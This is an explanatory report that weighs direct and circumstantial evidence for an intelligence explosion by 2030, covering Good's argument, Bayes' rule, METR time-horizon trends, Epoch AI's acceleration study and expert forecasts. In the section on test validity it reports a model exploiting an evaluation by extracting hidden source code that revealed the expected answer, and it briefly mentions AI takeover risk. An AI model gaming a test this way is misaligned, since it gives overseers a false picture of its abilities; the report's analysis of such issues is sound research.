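# Circumstantial and direct evidence for a near-term intelligence explosion

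## The question and the two kinds of evidence

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and years of progress happen in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s and relies on a feedback loop: designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine good enough at it can design its own successor, which should be better still at the job. Nobody has yet observed such an explosion. Some researchers think one may be near, citing rising test scores, heavy investment and the growing share of AI research that AI systems do. Sceptics reply that there is no accepted scientific theory of what general intelligence requires, so nobody can know whether present methods will reach it. The two camps disagree about some facts, but more about how much those facts should change a person's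 credence, the probability from 0 to 1 that the person gives to a claim.

### Good's argument

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later authors often cut that condition from the quotation.

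This definition sets the starting point very high, since a machine that far outdoes every human at everything is already superintelligent. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with human-level ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, but this was a hunch. Most later versions of the argument start the loop earlier, with AI systems that can do the work of human AI researchers.

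Good also left a step unstated, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord supplies in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The process has to repeat, with each system building a successor that is better than itself at building AI. Even then, the improvements may shrink from one generation to the next. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for every version of the process, including those that only multiply the speed of progress by some factor and those whose gains quickly fizzle out. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument against the other two outcomes.

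The philosopher David Chalmers made the steps explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate effort to stop the work. With the premises separated, a critic has to say which one is wrong. Someone who expects human-level AI but thinks further gains will be slow and hard rejects the last premise and can keep the first.

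Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Chalmers lists other early forecasts, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of an explosion by 2021, which Yudkowsky later disowned. Both dates have passed. The misses are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they are little evidence for or against the argument's conditional claim about what would happen if such a machine existed.

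### Three claims and two dates

Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, uses different thresholds. It counts a system as AGI when it matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as ASI, a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The median human cannot do frontier AI research, so a system could meet the paper's standard for AGI and still be unable to start the loop. A forecast of AGI is therefore not necessarily a forecast of automated AI research.

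Arguments about an intelligence explosion often run together three claims:

1. By a given date, AI systems will be able to do all the work of developing better AI without human labour (full automation of AI research).
2. Full automation would start an acceleration that sustains itself.
3. ASI will exist by a given date, with or without an explosion.

AI could automate research without causing lasting acceleration, as Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill explain in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Progress speeds up when AI takes over research from humans, but it may then slow down again if each round of improvement yields too little to power the next. Whether it does depends on how much extra output a doubling of research effort produces. Davidson and colleagues would still call it an intelligence explosion if automation made progress very fast and the pace then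 levelled off. This report uses a stricter definition, under which that would be a large speed-up but not an explosion.

They also separate loops that run at different speeds. AI can improve software and design better chips, and with robots it could build more chips. Training a leading model took about three months when they wrote, while a new chip factory takes years. An explosion that had to wait for new factories might still happen, but it could hardly complete more than a round or two before the end of 2030. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies the software loop alone. It defines a software-driven explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration with human labour and compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment with AI) held fixed.

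ASI could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: running AGI at greater scale, a paradigm shift in AI methods, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. Several could operate at once, but only the last is Good's loop, so someone who doubts that acceleration would sustain itself can still expect ASI within a few decades.

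The reverse case, an explosion without ASI, is less familiar. Ord points out that many recent models of the explosion track how efficiently AI runs on a given stock of computers. In these models, the quantity of AI labour explodes while each AI worker stays as clever as before. Ord treats such models as a lower bound, because the same workers could also do research on making AI more intelligent. Still, if human-level AI researchers multiplied rapidly and then hit a ceiling, the result would be an explosion without ASI.

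Two windows apply throughout, counted from December 2026. The short one closes at the end of 2030 and concerns the explosion. The long one runs for thirty years, to the end of 2056, and concerns ASI. For the short window the first two claims have to hold together, and soon:

P(explosion by 2030) ≈ P(full automation early enough) × P(self-sustaining acceleration, given full automation)

A person who gives each factor a credence of 0.5 gets 0.25. The formula is approximate because the acceleration might become self-sustaining while humans still do some of the work. The formula doesn't apply to the long window, because slower routes to ASI add to the total probability.

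### Direct and circumstantial evidence

The distinction between direct and circumstantial evidence comes from law. The Ninth Circuit's *6.8 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, defines direct evidence as direct proof of a fact, such as testimony about what a witness personally saw, heard or did, and circumstantial evidence as proof of one or more facts from which the jury can find another fact. California's civil jury instructions, CACI (2003), give the example of a jet plane. A witness who saw the plane cross the sky gives direct evidence that it flew over, while a witness who saw only the kind of white trail that jets leave gives circumstantial evidence.

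Under both instructions, neither kind of evidence counts for more, and jurors decide what each item is worth, although "circumstantial" has come to mean weak in everyday speech. A suspect's DNA on a weapon is circumstantial evidence, but a sensible juror may well trust it more than a bystander's two-second glimpse of a face in the dark, which is direct evidence. Circumstantial evidence differs in requiring an extra inference. The Eleventh Circuit's *3.3 Consideration of Direct and Circumstantial Evidence* describes it as proof of a "chain of facts and circumstances", and a chain can break at any link. The step from a test score to general ability is one link, and the step from general ability to automated research is another.

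In the strict legal sense, all present evidence about an intelligence explosion would be circumstantial, because nobody can witness a future event. This report uses the terms more loosely. Direct evidence is evidence about the mechanism itself, either a tested theory of what general intelligence requires or measurements of the loop in which AI improves AI, such as the acceleration that AI companies have begun to measure in their own research. Circumstantial evidence, such as benchmark trends, investment and expert opinion, bears on the explosion only through a further inference. Direct evidence can still be poor, and a badly designed measurement of the loop may deserve less trust than a long, steady trend.

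Some critics ask for direct observation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that the intelligence explosion is still what it was in 1965, an elegant possibility that nobody has observed despite sixty years of effort and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that if people wait until they are certain about the explosion, it will be too late to prepare for it. They call this the "evidence dilemma." It is a good reason to prepare early, and much of the preparation they have in mind would waste little if the explosion never came, but it is not evidence that an explosion is more likely. Whether sixty years without an explosion make one less likely is a separate question with a fairly exact answer.

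### Bayes' rule

The standard method for revising a credence in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Prior odds are the odds before taking the evidence into account, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

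The Ninth Circuit's example of circumstantial evidence illustrates the rule. You wake up, see a wet sidewalk and wonder whether it rained in the night. If it rains on one night in five, the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4. If the sidewalk is wet after 95% of rainy nights and after 10% of dry ones, because somebody has cleaned the street or left a hose on, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9.5 to 4, a probability of about 70%.

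If the neighbour instead waters the garden before dawn nearly every day, so that the sidewalk is wet after 90% of dry nights, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.06 and a wet sidewalk raises the probability of rain only from 20% to 21%. The wet sidewalk is now weak evidence of rain because the rival explanation accounts for it almost as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors is central to Bayesian reasoning.

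Direct evidence can be weaker than circumstantial evidence. If a half-asleep friend reports having seen rain, and gives such a report after 90% of rainy nights and 20% of dry ones, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 and the probability of rain is 53%. The friend's report is therefore weaker evidence than the wet sidewalk was before the neighbour took up gardening.

The same test applies to the sixty years without an explosion. Suppose an explosion can start only once AI systems do most or all of AI research. No such systems existed between 1965 and 2025, so we would expect no explosion in those years whether or not automation would set one off, and the likelihood ratio for the claim that it would is close to 1. The absence of an explosion does count against forecasts like Good's, in which automation would have arrived decades ago. *Humanity in the Age of AI* notes that believers sometimes appeal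 to a capability threshold that AI has not yet reached, and criticizes this reply with some justification. If believers can always move the threshold beyond the latest system, no observation can count against them. They can answer this objection by naming in advance a measurement of the loop that would change their minds.

Priors matter as much as evidence. An online *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* lists, among his reasons for doubt, that long-lasting exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, Thorstad starts from low prior odds. If two people agree that some body of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the one who started at 20% should now be at about 71%, and the one who started at 1% should be at only about 9%. They can agree on every fact and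 on how strongly each one counts as evidence, and still end up far apart. Their disagreement is then about the prior, and an event without precedent has no record of past cases to settle it.

Good knew this difficulty well. In his 1965 paper, he insisted that a rational person should take both the initial probabilities and the "weights of evidence" into account in every practical inference, and recalled that very few statisticians seemed to accept this in 1950. (A weight of evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so we can add the weights of independent pieces of evidence, though signs about AI are often not independent.) He also named estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred as one of the main difficulties in his subject. He was writing about how brains and machines recall information, but the remark applies equally to an intelligence explosion.

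### An argument from indirect signs in 2012

The first careful attempt to collect the evidence was *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It came before the modern period of AI, when large neural networks were only beginning to win image-recognition contests and no chatbot could hold a sensible conversation. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow it through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value.

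Muehlhauser and Salamon considered what would speed up or slow down AI development, because they did not trust experts' predicted dates and did not think anyone could infer AI's arrival from the growth of computer hardware. The factors that would speed it up were cheaper hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets, progress in neuroscience, and the prospect of money and power for whoever built AI first. Progress would slow if chips stopped improving steadily, easy discoveries ran out, society collapsed, or people decided not to proceed. They were not confident either that AI would arrive within the century or that it would not.

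That caution was right for the evidence they had. Growing datasets and cheaper chips were about as likely in a world where AGI would take 150 years as in one where it would take 30, so the likelihood ratio between the two was modest. Such evidence could make AGI this century a serious possibility, but it did little to narrow down the decade. Two years earlier, Chalmers had reached a similar position from a different argument. He thought the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. His credence in human-level AI before 2100 was somewhere over one-half, but he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

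Muehlhauser and Salamon based their case for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence on the differences between software and brains. Software can run on more and faster hardware, and its designers can edit it. Copying matters most for the loop, because the first AI able to do AI research would soon be thousands of AI researchers. These arguments are closer to direct evidence than anything in the list of accelerators because they concern the mechanism itself. But they establish only that the research workforce could grow very quickly, not how much better AI becomes when more researchers work on it. Without an estimate of that effect, nobody can tell whether the result would be an explosion or a burst of progress that dies down.

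In 2012 there was hardly anything to measure. Ord cites some early, minor cases of AI partly automating AI research, and the oldest, from 2016, is a system that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks.

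## What trends in AI capability show

People who think an intelligence explosion is near most often cite the growth of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a chart showing that time horizons have risen since 2019. The chart is circumstantial evidence because it covers only AI performance on test tasks, mostly in software.

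### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 70% on a test is little evidence of what an AI could do in a real job. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a more concrete unit. They rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then looked for the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a newcomer can start without background knowledge and that a computer can score. It pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person distorts less than the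 ordinary kind. An AI agent (a model with tools, working in a loop so that it can act step by step) then tries each task six times. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the AI succeeds, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the formula gives 1/2.

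Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The writer Benjamin Todd gives its 80% horizon as about one hour in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Fitting the curve to those two points gives a b of about 0.56 and predicts success on roughly a third of tasks that take a person forty hours.

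A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average, and the rate differs from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project. An engineer who already knows the code would be faster, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day of that engineer's work.

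### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's model o3. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was still 196 days for models since 2019, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

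Part of that speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. Still, growth has been faster since 2024 than before on both suites.

Forecasters who knew the data well were too cautious. In mid-January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Opus 4.6 reached half her median estimate within weeks. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows that recent models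 such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase per year, compared with a little over threefold on the original trend.

The full title of the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One cause is that METR has few tasks left that the models fail. It needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, so the upper end of the curve is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR began to warn that readings above 16 hours on the suite it was then using were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. In January, METR had human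 times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. The November suite adds much longer tasks.

These weaknesses seem to affect the horizon estimates more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for that.

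### An extrapolation

If the trend continues, the horizon will grow from its present length h to a target T in d × log₂(T/h), where d is the doubling time. In the table, h is the 50% horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026, and a year of work is 2,000 hours.

| Target task | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2.1 | February 2028 | July 2027 |
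| One year | 5.6 | March 2030 | October 2028 |
| Ten years | 9.0 | February 2032 | November 2029 |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four brings the projected date for the year-long task forward by 17 months, though both dates fall before the end of 2030. The date for the ten-year task falls inside the window only with the four-month doubling time. Nobody knows which task length matters, because no one has shown what horizon an AI would need to do all the work of AI research, or even that any horizon would be enough.

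The dates also depend on how reliable the AI must be. If the gap between the two horizons stays as wide as it was for Opus 4.6, requiring 80% success adds 3.6 doublings, which take 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

The calculation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Outside that range, the relation was close to what METR had assumed. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability* (2026), argues more generally that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each step is the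 same amount hotter. Without such a scale, a straight line on METR's chart shows that horizons grow exponentially but not whether ability does.

Some people expect the trend to steepen. Todd reports their reasoning that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks has learned most of what it needs for several months. A reader commenting on Todd's essay objected that a junior programmer who can deliver a multi-week feature is not necessarily ready to lead a project of a million lines of code. Others expect the trend to level off. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and saw no slowdown that would suggest an S-curve. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the fit can't rule out the trend levelling off later.

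This trend would be fairly probable even if no explosion were near. Horizons doubled every seven months for years while AI did little AI research, and coding is a product that companies work hard to improve. Suppose the chance of seeing fast growth in 2026 is 0.95 if an explosion is coming by the end of 2030 and 0.6 if it isn't. These are guesses, but they give a modest likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises a credence of 20% to 28%. If horizons had stalled at an hour, the same guesses would have given a ratio of one to eight and cut the credence from 20% to 3%.

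### Has progress accelerated?

An intelligence explosion would involve accelerating progress, so acceleration would be stronger evidence for one than steady exponential growth, which can occur without a feedback loop. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, looked for acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number; the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

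A curve that can bend will nearly always match past data better than a straight line, so a close fit proves little. Epoch AI instead compared eight candidates, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each one to the early data, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. It also dropped observations to check whether the best curve's lead depended on a few of them.

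On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines rather than a single one, with one line for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the study couldn't determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not trained their models for such constrained conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in trend.

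The study is strong evidence that progress sped up but much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, because the speedup has another good explanation. Around 2024, companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models use more compute while answering. New methods like these would speed up progress whether or not AI was improving AI. The finding is still evidence against the assumption that progress can speed up only after AI takes over the research. If another equally important method arrives before 2030, the dates in the table should be earlier.

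If an explosion were already under way, doubling times should keep shrinking. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay on the January data, calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models and predicted a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. The November figure of 3.6 months shows neither the predicted slowdown nor a further speed-up. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed in between, but the two figures fit a single speed-up followed by a steady rate.

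A single model can be misleading evidence of a trend. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Claude Mythos Preview showed about six months of progress in two months, and in the spring of 2026 Todd asked whether the feedback loop had started. He thought it more plausible that the jump was a fluke, that Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index, or that the company had used an unusually large amount of training compute, an increase it could not keep repeating.

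Todd's favourite indicator is revenue, because paying customers are harder to fool than benchmarks are to game. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this even if no single company's growth does. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd describes much the same pattern, with OpenAI growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

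### The argument from inputs

A different argument assumes that present methods would produce AGI with enough compute, but that the amount needed is uncertain by many powers of ten. According to *METR Time Horizons*, training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. At that pace, companies are moving quickly through the plausible range and may reach the required amount. They can't sustain this growth for long, because further scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI has not arrived by then, many years of slower gains in efficiency would follow. Some people inside AI companies have therefore held forecasts for AGI's arrival with two peaks, one soon and one much later.

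A calculation shows where the humps come from. Suppose someone is sure that enough compute would do it, and spreads their credence about how much is needed evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, it will increase 150-fold in the four years to the end of 2030. That is 2.2 orders of magnitude, or 22% of the credence. If growth then drops to 1.3-fold a year, the following 26 years cover three more orders of magnitude, or 30%. The chance per year is therefore about 5% before 2031 and about 1% after it. Spreading the credence over twenty orders of magnitude would halve all these probabilities, so the results depend heavily on the range, which has to be assumed.

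The argument also requires that every input AGI needs is growing or already plentiful, a premise its defenders often leave unstated. Compute is growing, but AGI may also need a way to keep learning after training, or an idea nobody has had yet. European potters had clay, fuel and skill for centuries, but they couldn't have made hard porcelain just by building bigger kilns. They needed the right mixture, which experimenters in Saxony found in 1708. Someone who thinks the premise is 50% likely to be true, and expects no AGI before 2031 if it is false, should cut the 22% to 11%.

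The record of 2024 and 2025 offers evidence both for and against this premise. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years of faster doubling left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, without faster growth in compute costs. So researchers can find a missing idea, and it can be cheap. But this also means that progress depended on ideas as well as chips, and new ideas can't be scheduled as data centres can.

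The growth in compute would be almost as likely even if no explosion were near. Companies buy chips because they expect AI to become more valuable, and they would do so even if that expectation were wrong. The inputs argument is still a reason to start with a higher prior for an explosion in these few years than in a typical few years later in the century.

### Tasks that a computer can check

METR's tasks and the mathematics tests can be scored automatically. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that this was true of every task in METR's original suite, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Automatic scoring makes a task convenient for both testing and training, so benchmarks sample most heavily from the work that AI is learning fastest. Epoch AI likewise cautions that its three accelerating measures lean towards programming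 and mathematics, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up. The three measures also largely test the same models, trained in similar ways, so multiplying their likelihood ratios together would count one fact about reinforcement learning three times.

In its November update, METR tested models on work that is harder to verify. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which is a small part of real AI research, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the result. For an intelligence explosion, these failures matter more than another doubling of the coding horizon, because fully automating AI research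 includes choosing what to investigate and judging whether the answer is good.

Some of the gap may appear inside the companies too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI, including OpenAI's in *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the horizons Naam derives from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the same models' horizons in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. The comparison is partly shaky because Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements. Naam also acknowledges the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some real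 tasks may be impossible. Even if the true factor is only 5, the table's dates are at least nine months too early for ordinary work.

A test can also fail to measure what it was designed to measure. If its questions or answers were in the training data (contamination), a high score may reflect memorization. METR keeps some of its tasks private partly to prevent this, but an agent can still cheat during the test. METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit the test. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

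Even a genuine success at a hard task can mean either that AI has become more generally intelligent or that the task requires less general intelligence than people thought. For decades, many people took chess to be a mark of general intelligence. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could do nothing except play chess. The sensible conclusion was that people had overestimated how much general intelligence chess requires. The same question is harder to answer for AI's recent mathematical discoveries, because the systems behind them can do many other things.

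Bayes' rule shows how much a success supports each explanation. Suppose you are 80% sure that a task requires general intelligence, and you give a new system a 5% chance of having it. A system with general intelligence would certainly succeed. A system without it has no chance if the task requires general intelligence, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If the system succeeds, your credence that it has general intelligence should rise from 5% to 34%. But your credence that the task requires general intelligence should fall from 80% to 28%, so the most likely explanation is that you misjudged the task.

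A second task can help to separate the two. Suppose the same system then fails to design a single useful evaluation. If a generally intelligent system would fail in this way 20% of the time and any other system 90% of the time, the probability that this system is generally intelligent drops from 34% to about 10%. If a later model's designs start to win over METR's staff, the same reasoning will raise the probability by more than the failure lowered it, because with these figures a success is eight times as probable from a generally intelligent system as from any other.

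## What expert opinion and forecasts add

Some of the people who build and study AI work with models that nobody outside their companies can use, so their opinions might contain information that the public charts lack. But those opinions might also be based only on the same charts and some wishful thinking.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Under the interviewers' definition, an intelligence explosion eventually no longer needs humans. The interviewers asked participants whether they expected one, what might hold it back and what evidence would change their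 minds.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. The most common was a shortage of compute, which came up in 11 interviews. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying out experiments, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would produce plenty of ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. When models designed evaluations for METR, they produced useless ones, which fits that view.

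The figure of 20 out of 25 concerns how bad the risk is, not how probable it is. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 10% likely can still consider it the most urgent risk. Field and colleagues report no median dates or probabilities and make no claim about a consensus in the field.

Opinions differed most between researchers at companies and those at universities. Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

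### Surveys and forecasting panels

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, assuming that science continued undisrupted. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

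The answers depended heavily on the wording. The 50% date was 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 when it was about machines being able to perform every occupation. A machine that outperforms humans at every task could presumably perform every occupation too, so the two dates should be close together. Because they are 69 years apart, neither can be a settled opinion about when such machines will exist.

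The researchers also assessed the feedback-loop argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. A majority thought there was at least about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. This is some support for the second of the three claims, that automation would start a lasting acceleration, though progress could speed up that much for a while without the acceleration sustaining itself.

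The more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the eighth round, from April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be graded, reports a median date of 2050 for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs.

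This definition covers law, medicine, management and much else, so AI could take over AI research long before meeting it. The panel also answered before the mathematical discoveries and company measurements of the following autumn. For both reasons, the 2050 forecast is weak evidence against automated AI research by 2030.

In an earlier LEAP survey, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. They misleadingly reported the 23% result for the rapid scenario as if it were the probability of that scenario. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected some colleagues to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

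Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But companies also look for new methods, so a respondent could doubt scaling and still expect AGI soon if they thought researchers, or AI systems helping them, would find the methods needed.

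### The forecasts of November 2026

Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR assessed how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project made the largest change. The group had previously published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI research is automated during 2027. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This means an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than swap the AI for a team of the best humans in the world. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

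Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, gave his forecast in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He describes superintelligence as AI much better than humans at almost everything, and says people would have little chance of controlling it. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he spoke as a private citizen.

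Patel had changed his mind three days earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that progress will then speed up enormously.

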